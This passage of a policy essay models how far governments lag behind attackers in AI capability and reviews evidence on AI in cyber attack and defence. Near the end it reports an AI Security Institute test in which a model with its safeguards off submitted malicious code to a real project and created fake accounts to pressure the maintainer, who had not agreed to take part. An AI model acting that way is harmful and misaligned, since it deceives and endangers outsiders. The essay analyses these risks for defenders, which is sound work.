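If the state's lag stays at 18 months, its threshold rises as fast as the newest models improve. With K = 10 and capability doubling every six months, the threshold is always 10/8, or 1.25, times the capability of the newest model. The government has to keep buying software and retraining people just to preserve that margin. The absolute gap between the newest model and the state's still widens. If their capabilities are 8 and 1 today, they will be 16 and 2 in six months, and the gap will have grown from 7 to 14. Whether the wider gap matters depends on which contest function is more accurate.

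A shrinking lag raises the threshold relative to the frontier. If the government cuts its lag from 18 months to 12, the threshold goes from 1.25 to 2.5 times the newest model's capability. But if the doubling time also falls from six months to three over the same period, the threshold drops to 10/16, or about 0.6 times the newest model's capability, and the government is less safe than when it started, despite its shorter lag.

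A growing lag is harder to notice because the state's own systems keep getting better. Suppose the government falls another month behind the newest AI every four months. Its threshold still doubles every eight months, but an attacker with the newest model could win after about eight months, and an attacker with six-month-old AI could win after a little under three years. If the government stopped upgrading, those attackers would need only two months and eight months, respectively.

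Real organisations upgrade in steps, buying a system and using it for years before replacing it. Suppose an agency takes 12 months to get a new model into service and then keeps it for two years. Its lag grows from 12 months to 36 before dropping back. At the slower pace, with K = 10, an attacker with six-month-old AI can win whenever the lag exceeds about 26 months, which is the last ten months of every two-year cycle. If the agency replaced the model every year, with the same 12-month delay, its lag would never exceed 24 months and that attacker could never win. Contracts that let an agency swap in a newer model could therefore matter as much as a quick first purchase. An attacker may also be able to work out from public procurement notices how long to wait before attacking.

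### How a capability reaches attackers

An attacker's lag is short partly because the cost of reproducing any given AI capability falls quickly. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell because computing became cheaper and better algorithms needed less of it.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, distinguishes two effects of AI training becoming more efficient. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less spending on computation for training, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same spending produces a more capable model. If a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, the large company reaches a dangerous capability first,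 followed by the medium-sized company and then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company has a more capable model.

The access effect brings capabilities to attackers, and the performance effect keeps the biggest developers ahead of them. A government benefits from that lead only if it uses those developers' newest models. A ministry 18 months behind could be using weaker AI than the criminals it is trying to stop, even if companies in its own country make the best models in the world.

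The lead can also disappear if a dangerous capability has a ceiling, because slower developers then catch up with the leaders. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress makes little difference. In the lag calculation, the attacker's edge shrinks to 1 once both sides reach the ceiling. A government is then safe if K is more than 1 and unsafe if K is less than 1, however early or late it adopted. Pilz, Heim and Brown similarly say that the offence-defence balance may be most decisive near a ceiling, though a defender could still gain by running more copies.

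The basic calculation assumes that everyone trains their own models. But an attacker can skip the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model, paying for access to a closed one or stealing its parameters. Measurements of the gap between open and closed models are therefore a better guide to when attackers will get a given capability than training costs are.

### How far behind the attackers are

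Open-weight models are still several months behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the gap at about three months in October 2025. By May 2026 Epoch AI estimated an average of four months, a difference in capability similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

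Mozilla estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by 4.4 months. At the pace it measured, this means the closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the task length kept doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch's figures show no such convergence, so the two rates are probably unreliable over long periods.

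For hacking, the gap seems to be at the longer end. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. Taking over one of the networks required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On that network, it matched closed models released just under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Nobody was defending the networks, so the results are a better guide to how models compare with one another than to whether they would succeed against a real ministry. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most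 capable open-weight model at hacking when it appeared, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

The measured gap for its successor, GLM-5.3, depends heavily on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for finding known flaws, which would suggest no gap. It came behind both on a second benchmark, for building working attacks. Epoch's Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined several tests and put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

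An a of 6 is therefore a fair guess for a group that hacks with open-weight models. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because these comparisons start from the closed model's release, and its developer had the capability before then. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This gives some idea of the lag for a rival state that relies on its own developers. For a misaligned AI running on its developer's computers, a is zero, so the state's entire lag counts.

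### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the months before a capability spreads an adaptation buffer, which defenders can use. The buffer begins when people can clearly see what the leading models do or soon will do, and ends when the capability becomes widely available.

Toner distinguishes a frontier target for policy, which is whatever systems are most advanced at the time, from a fixed-capability target, which is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. Governments can keep watching the frontier because reaching it always takes enormous computers. But a particular ability becomes cheaper every year, so keeping it from terrorists gets steadily harder. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start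 by watching the big enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large piece of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

Her argument is aimed at people who want to indefinitely prevent dangerous AI from spreading, including Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down model parameters and building safeguards into models. She accepts that each of these measures may have a use, but objects to relying on them for more than a couple of years.

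Delaying the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping leading models private for a while, lengthens the buffer. So does forecasting the capability sooner. Suppose a model that can disable a payments system appears in January, and an open-weight equivalent follows in June. A bank regulator that acts when the first model appears has five months. If tests had given three months' warning, it would have eight. But if the regulator takes a year to agree on new rules and the banks take another year to follow them, neither five nor eight months is enough.

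The ability an attacker needs stays fixed only if the defender doesn't improve. The skill needed to bring down the power grid rises when its operators fix their systems, so that threshold is relative. But if a hospital never updates its software, the skill needed to break into it stays the same, and cheap AI will eventually be good enough. Some people reply that defenders can always use a newer model than the attackers have. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, as one part of using the buffer.

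She doesn't promise that buffers will be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer, or several threats might arrive at once. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape control, where there may be no time between the capability existing and an attacker having it.

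### What to do with the time

Using the buffer need not mean adopting AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* traces the path from a capability to a disaster: somebody develops it, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can step in at any of the last three stages. For an attack on a power grid by terrorists with AI, the measures might be:

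- Avoidance, which makes the attack less likely to happen. Countries could agree to pursue and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders.
- Defence, which makes the attack less likely to succeed. Grid operators could use AI to find and fix flaws, and warn one another of intrusions.
- Remedy, which limits the damage after a success. Hospitals could have backup power, and cities could practise restarting the grid.

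In the lag calculation, most of these remedies raise K. A diesel generator works just as well when the ministry's AI is three years old, so such remedies are especially useful to a government that is bad at buying software. They also help against attacks nobody foresaw. But doubling K makes up for less delay as AI progress speeds up. It offsets six months of delay when capability doubles every six months, and only three months when it doubles every three.

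Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting by repeating a cycle of spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Societies can be slow to act even when they know what to do. The paper notes that countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The speed of the whole cycle matters because a government that completes it once every three years will be responding to threats from AI models that are several generations old.

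A 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explains why attackers don't face the same delay. The two are known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly, because firms have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before they see much benefit. They don't apply that argument to misuse, since an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a similar observation, that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

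Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restriction, even though they don't think the danger is small. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. To keep capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps control the movement of researchers, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo these controls. They would rather put the effort into testing the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and into screening orders for synthetic DNA.

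Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software that finds flaws automatically. For years, such tools have searched far faster than any person, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and the tools became a standard part of security. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were not painless. In the early days of computer worms, 15-year-olds could take down major websites. A fragile government might not survive a period like that, even though an online shop could.

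Kapoor and Narayanan also say that restrictions can gain only a few months. That may be right, but how much a few months helps depends on how fast capability grows. In the case where capability doubles every three months, K = 10 and d = 18, an attacker with six-month-old AI wins with an edge of 16. If every open-weight release came three months later, the attacker's AI would be nine months old, the edge would be 8 and the state would hold. At the slower pace the state was holding anyway, so the delay would change nothing. Delays help most when a state is close to its threshold, and they have to apply to each new generation of models. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept milder steps that give defenders time, such as voluntary testing before release.

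The greatest difficulty with resilience is that it needs a competent state. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to help thousands of small organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan write that decades of accumulating veto points and procedures have made it hard for the US government to act. They suspect this is why restricting a few AI companies looks attractive, since a president can do it alone. They see this as a reason to repair the government, but it is also a reason to doubt that resilience will arrive in time. A country with a weak civil service but firm control over its few AI companies might reasonably choose restriction instead.

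### Why governments are slow

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that how fast a new way of fighting spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing was cheap but required militant groups to change how they worked. Older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, were less likely to adopt it than younger ones. In Horowitz's account, organisations adapt more easily if they are young, experiment a lot and don't define their purpose by one way of doing things.

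AI is cheap to try but hard to reorganise around, so by this theory an organisation's age and habits should affect adoption more than its budget does. That favours a new armed group over an old ministry. It may also favour a small country building its digital services from scratch over a rich one with fifty years of accumulated systems.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that countries benefit from technologies with very broad uses, such as electricity, by spreading them through the whole economy, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained many mechanical engineers and spread machine-based manufacturing more widely. The United States became the leading economy.

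Ding's theory is about national economies over several decades, so it only loosely fits a ministry facing an attack next year. It does suggest that the state's d should not be the lag of its best unit. For example, an intelligence agency might be three months behind the newest models while a payroll office is 36 months behind. If K = 10, capability doubles every six months and the attacker's model is six months old, the agency is safe but the payroll office faces an edge of 32, which is well above K. If the attacker can stop soldiers' pay, the government may fall even though its intelligence agency is well defended.

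Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) lists practical obstacles to adoption in the US federal government. Agencies struggle to hire technical people. Much of their data is sensitive, inconsistent or still on paper. Old computer systems don't work well with new ones, and purchasing rules are convoluted. Officials take a risk by trying something new but get little reward if it succeeds. In *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series*, Hague, Roisman and colleagues (2025) report that participants thought agencies have to spend more on people and well-organised data before AI saves them anything, which is a problem when the aim is to cut costs.

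Budget and approval schedules alone account for much of the delay. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year starts. If capability doubles every six months, the newest models will be eight times as capable by the time the money arrives. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new tool may need another six to nine months for approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

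Some of this caution is sensible. Brookings mentions a Dutch government that fell partly because of a highly publicised failure of this kind of technology. Forethought worries about adopting AI too slowly and about adopting it carelessly, and argues that the first can cause the second. If agencies put off AI for years and then a crisis strikes, they will buy in a hurry, with little testing, few experts of their own and less power to bargain with suppliers.

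Suppose capability doubles every six months and a government, in a panic, halves its lag from 18 months to nine. The shorter lag alone would multiply its threshold by about 2.8. But if the rush also introduced enough errors and new weaknesses to cut K from 10 to below 3.5, the government would have been safer waiting. Forethought suggests preparing for such a moment by lining up teams of outside experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, and by deciding beforehand which safeguards nobody may skip.

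### What governments have adopted so far

No published figure gives d directly. Surveys count the officials who use AI or the projects that agencies have started, but neither count shows how old the AI is or whether it would help the government withstand an attack.

The US federal government has the most detailed records. Brookings found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the number in 2023. Part of the increase comes from clearer reporting rules, and agencies disagree about what counts as one use. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses whose status was known were still pilots or not yet in service. Large agencies accounted for 76 per cent of all uses, while the 11 small agencies that reported had 60 between them. Some uses bear directly on keeping order, including 170 at the Justice Department and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security that supported law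 enforcement.

The federal government is shorter of technical staff than of AI projects. Fewer than 3 per cent of the 56,000 technical jobs it has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. The share rose to about 8 per cent by 2024, but hiring then dropped, and the 2025 job cuts may have removed many of the newest specialists, who were the easiest to dismiss.

Ordinary officials seem much less behind. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Gallup's Christos Makridis, reports that 43 per cent of American public employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17 per cent in mid-2023. This compares with 41 per cent of private employees. Use several times a week was only slightly more common among private employees, at 25 per cent compared with 21 per cent of public employees. The comparison slightly favours the government because a larger share of its employees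 work at desks.

These results weaken the claim that government is hopelessly behind, but they concern the easiest kind of adoption. An official can ask a chatbot to tidy up a memo without anyone's permission. Before AI can monitor a tax system for intruders, an agency must give it access, decide what it may do and train someone to respond at any hour. Only 37 per cent of public employees told Gallup that their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53 per cent in the private sector. Management also seems to matter, since in public bodies that had adopted AI, 65 per cent of employees with supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 37 per cent of those without.

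Defence is well ahead of the civilian agencies, at least in spending. Forethought put the Defense Department's share of federal AI contracts at 70 to 90 per cent, although the department has historically accounted for a minority of federal spending on information technology. The department and some of the intelligence agencies don't have to report their uses of AI to the public inventory, so the figures from Brookings leave out the organisations most involved in national defence. The armed forces' lead offers some reassurance about invasion, but less about attacks on the civilian offices that pay people, keep records and run emergency services, which an attacker could target instead.

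Britain also has more plans than working systems. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023. Of the 87 that replied, 37 per cent had put AI into use, typically for one or two purposes, and 70 per cent were testing or planning it. The survey is three years old, and use has surely grown. Old equipment may be the more lasting obstacle. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2025 that an estimated 28 per cent of central government's computer systems were outdated "legacy" technology, which is hard to connect to new AI and often easier to attack.

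## What the record of AI in cyber attack and defence shows

Attackers and defenders already use capable AI against each other on computer networks, so cyber is the best place to look for evidence of whether a defender's threshold can keep up with an attacker's tools. Most of that evidence is counts of software flaws and break-ins, which need careful reading because a government can suffer thousands of break-ins without coming close to falling.

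### Why the opponents matter

In the 2010s most scholars and policymakers believed cyberspace favours the attacker. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Rebecca Slayton (2017) argued that nobody can say which side has the advantage without knowing who is fighting and what each side wants. For one operation between one pair of opponents, she compared the value of the attack minus its cost with the value of the defence minus its cost. The costs depend mainly on how well each side manages complicated technology and how complicated its goal is.

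In the policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton grants that a large system has so many flaws that its defender is unlikely to find them all first. But the defender has full access to the system, can check for common errors before using it and can keep the software up to date. She thinks attackers have mostly succeeded because organisations checked and updated their systems badly, and because stealing a file is a fairly simple goal.

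Damaging machinery is harder. Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, a worm designed by the United States and Israel that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment facilities in 2010. She estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran tens of millions, a ratio of very roughly 10 to 1 in the defender's favour. The attack set Iran's programme back by less than three months. Most of the attackers' money went on intelligence, because they needed to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. Engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person instead of storing it on a computer.

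This suggests that AI will make some attacks much cheaper and others only slightly cheaper. Suppose an operation like Stuxnet costs $300 million, with $100 million for hackers and $200 million for spies. If AI did nine-tenths of the hackers' work for almost nothing, the total would fall to $210 million. The cost of stealing files would fall from $1 million, nearly all of it for hackers' time, to about $100,000.

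Even a very high cost of attack may not protect a state from another state. In *Author’s Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton estimates that each side valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so neither had much reason to economise. A cost of $300 million keeps out criminals and small armed groups, but a rich government may be willing to pay it.

In his review *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Brandon Valeriano thought Stuxnet was probably an outlier and was more hopeful than Slayton about getting good statistics from breaches that become public. Slayton replied that victims hide many breaches and that successful intruders rarely reveal how often they failed first. She had asked an organiser of a US National Security Agency (NSA) defence exercise how many attempts it took to break in. Nobody had counted, because recording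 each attempt would have distracted the players. Even for Stuxnet, one of the most closely studied attacks in history, her own figures are right only to within about a factor of ten.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in the software a tax office uses. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, tell the people who maintain the software, write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and release it. The tax office then has to install it. Until it does, the release can make the office less safe, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

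AI has sped up the early steps much more than the later ones:

| Step | What AI does | What defenders still wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Finds flaws several times faster than before | Very little, if somebody is searching that software |
| Confirming and reporting | Builds a demonstration attack and drafts a report | A person to check the finding |
| Fixing | Proposes a change to the code | A maintainer, often a volunteer, to accept it |
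| Testing and releasing | Helps to write and run tests | Confidence that the fix adds no new problem |
| Installing | Helps with planning and checks | Every owner of the software to act |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The model also built an attack that would let someone forge certificates, the digital credentials that browsers use to check that a website, such as a bank's, is real. The maintainers have patched the library, but devices with the old version stay vulnerable until somebody updates them.

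As of May 2026, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview had taken two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so the typical wait was probably longer.

Waiting to fix software flaws has become more dangerous. Researchers who find a flaw have usually given its maintainers 90 days before telling the public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws the company reports in January 2027. The company explains that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

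Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each day that an attacker finds a flaw the defender knows about but hasn't fixed. The chance that an attacker finds it before it is fixed is about 36 per cent if the fix takes 90 days and 14 per cent if it takes 30. If better AI tripled the daily chance, the 30-day figure would rise to about 36 per cent. So when both sides can find the same flaws, the defender benefits only if the fix arrives quickly.

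Some flaws are hard to fix by a deadline, so Anthropic will agree separate timetables for those in software that is difficult to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for those in technical standards that many products follow. Some of these flaws are in the systems a government would most want to fix first.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used its AI Cyber Challenge to test how much of this work machines could do alone. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers inserted flaws into real open-source programs, and seven teams' AI systems searched for them. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of those. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems didn't have to persuade volunteers to accept the patches or hospitals to install them.

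### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders time with Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. This was in effect an attempt to use Toner's adaptation buffer. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software got access. Anthropic said it kept the model from the public because no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations. In October, its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered vetted security professionals three levels of access to the company's strongest models.

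*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a test of those levels on 50 hacking tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user and 46 at the level for defensive work. They blocked none at the level for people who test systems by attacking them with permission, and the model completed 34 of the tasks at that level. The head start therefore depends partly on how well Anthropic checks applicants and how well approved testers guard their accounts.

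In the first month, the partners reported more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

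Outsiders can't check the partners' figures, but they can check part of Anthropic's own search of open-source software. Early on, the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws there as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

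Companies fixed flaws in their own code faster than open-source maintainers did. In three weeks, customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Security, a tool that runs another Claude model. A company can order its own engineers to make a change, whereas Anthropic has to ask an open-source maintainer.

By October, people had reviewed about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies this review as the bottleneck. The service it announced lets projects receive findings directly, which gets reports out sooner but leaves more of the checking to the maintainers.

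### What the Glasswing numbers are worth

In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

In November, the security company VulnCheck published a harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. It also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them.

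Patrick Cornelißen (2026) compared these figures with Anthropic's in *Glasswing*, an article on his German technology site KIberblick. Maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the flaws, including some whose reports they never answered. That is about one in eight of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to them, which is the better comparison. Nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports had gone out through the new scanning service, so many maintainers probably had little time to respond. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

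The fact that only two of the flaws were exploited is weak evidence that the project was overhyped. Attackers have less chance to use a flaw if defenders find and patch it first, so we would expect few exploited flaws whether the project succeeded or the flaws were trivial. Telling these explanations apart would require an estimate of how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used.

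A fairer criticism is that AI findings can be wrong or overstate how serious a flaw is. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of one set of findings as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings and found one minor flaw. Of 34 later reports published by curl, the project rejected 19, judged six to be minor and had yet to decide on nine. False reports take up time that maintainers could spend fixing real flaws.

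A better measure of progress would be the share of all flaws that defenders have found. Defenders could in principle estimate the total number of flaws with the method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one team finds 100 flaws, a second finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists, then the first team found half of the second team's flaws. It has probably found about half of all the flaws, so there are about 200 in total.

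Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to well over 1,600 in early November. This could mean that searches are starting to overlap, which would put defenders further along the path that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. But nobody publishes how many flaws the other searchers found, so the total number of flaws can't be estimated from the overlap. Such an estimate would also tend to be too low, because every team finds the easy flaws first.

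More fixes are reaching the public. Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious flaws published each month by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the maintainers of Linux. It found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, around five times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This may be good news for vendors, but a small ministry must now work out which of about 80 serious flaws a day affect it.

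### More attacks, but how much damage?

An attempt, a breach and the lasting loss of a state function are different events. An attacker might try a thousand passwords at a pensions office without causing a breach. If one works, that is a breach, and the attacker might steal some names and addresses while the office carries on paying pensions. The state loses a function only if payments stop, and the loss is lasting only if staff can't restart them soon.

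Autumn 2026 was bad by the first of these measures. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. A criminal who buys resold access might be only days behind the newest public model, rather than about six months behind with an open-weight model.

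The NCSC found attackers using familiar methods with more speed and persistence and at lower cost. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This fits Slayton's view that poor management explains most successful attacks, and it means many organisations can raise their threshold without buying AI. But the small share of attacks that good practice would not prevent matters more when attackers can make many more attempts, as the earlier calculation with 100 offices showed.

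Japan's figures are a closer measure of actual breaches. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least a sevenfold rise in the daily rate. AI is a suspected factor in many of the cases, but the total doesn't separate them from the rest, and one flaw in a popular product can produce many reports. The total also counts a breach of a shop's customer list the same as a breach of a ministry.

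On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Attackers who target a power company would still have to do a good deal more to cut off the power, and even more to keep it off.

Defenders coped fairly well with the biggest scare of the autumn. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, found two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others protected themselves by temporarily limiting access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

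Patching flaws in a hurry can also cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the US aviation regulator caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

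Suppose one fix in a thousand takes down an important system. An agency that installs 500 fixes a month should expect an outage every two months. If it installs 2,500 a month with the same care, it should expect two or three outages every month. Better testing would reduce the number of outages but leave the flaws open for longer. An agency can partly avoid this trade-off by keeping a spare system running while it updates the main one.

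### A newest-generation attacker

All the attacks so far involved people, most of them probably using AI that was at least slightly behind the leading systems. In July 2026, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute showed some of what a leading system could do as an attacker. Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

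In this case, *a* in the earlier lag calculation was zero, so a state facing such a system would have no adaptation buffer. The test removed protections that apply to ordinary users of the model, so it provides little evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. Still, the maintainer was an outsider who hadn't agreed to take part in a test. Someone in that position has to rely on ordinary checks, such as a second person reviewing new code, to stop an attack they weren't warned about.

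### When the flaw is in the mathematics

A flaw in a cryptographic method can be much worse than a flaw in one program, because it weakens everything that relies on the method at once. Repair is also slow, because experts have to agree on a replacement and then each product that uses the old method needs an update.

AI has begun to find weaknesses of this kind. In July 2026, the AI model Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Two years of expert review had missed it, and the model found it in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no systems needed repair, and the discovery was a clear success for defence.

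Weaknesses in cryptographic methods already in use would be harder to handle. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

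Whether a pause would help depends on how soon somebody else would make the same discoveries. If rivals would need ten years, keeping quiet protects everyone while engineers prepare replacements, but if they would need only six months, a pause in the research could waste much of the time available for repair. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The rise in rediscovered software flaws supports her argument, although a deep mathematical result may be much harder to rediscover.

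### Two forecasts against the record

Caleb Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but described three developments that could reverse this. Evidence since then gives some support to all three, though not equally.

Withers' first concern is the cost of running the best AI. Suppose a government has 1,000 programs and $1 million to spend on checking them, or $1,000 for each. An attacker with $50,000 can spend it all on one program, 50 times what the government spends on it. In the published Glasswing results, however, people's time has been a tighter limit than computing costs. Much of the software is also shared, so one search of Firefox helps protect everybody who installs the update. The cost problem is probably worse for programs that only one government uses.

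The second concern is AI that carries out an entire attack without human help. Russia's cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly, Withers thinks, because sophisticated operations need months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. AI could remove that limit and let an army time its cyberattacks to match its advance. Mythos Preview has since become the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The attacks the NCSC described were faster versions of familiar ones, so the change Withers feared has at most begun.

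His third concern, unreliable AI, looks the best supported. If an attacker's AI fails 19 times in 20, the attacker can often try again. A defender whose AI writes a bad patch may shut down its own payroll system, and a maintainer who receives 19 false reports may miss the real one. Unreliability or haste hurt defenders in both curl's experience and the NSA outage. Neither case proves that attackers are ahead overall, since most of their failed attempts go unrecorded.

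*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, is more cautious. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 claims about its general character, then considered how AI might change each one. He identified 44 expected effects but no overall winner. That forecast has held up well, although one that allows for so many effects would be hard to prove wrong. Lohn also notes that published cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by a factor of a million. With estimates that far apart, nobody can say with much confidence how much it would cost to cross a given state's threshold.

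### Whose threshold has risen

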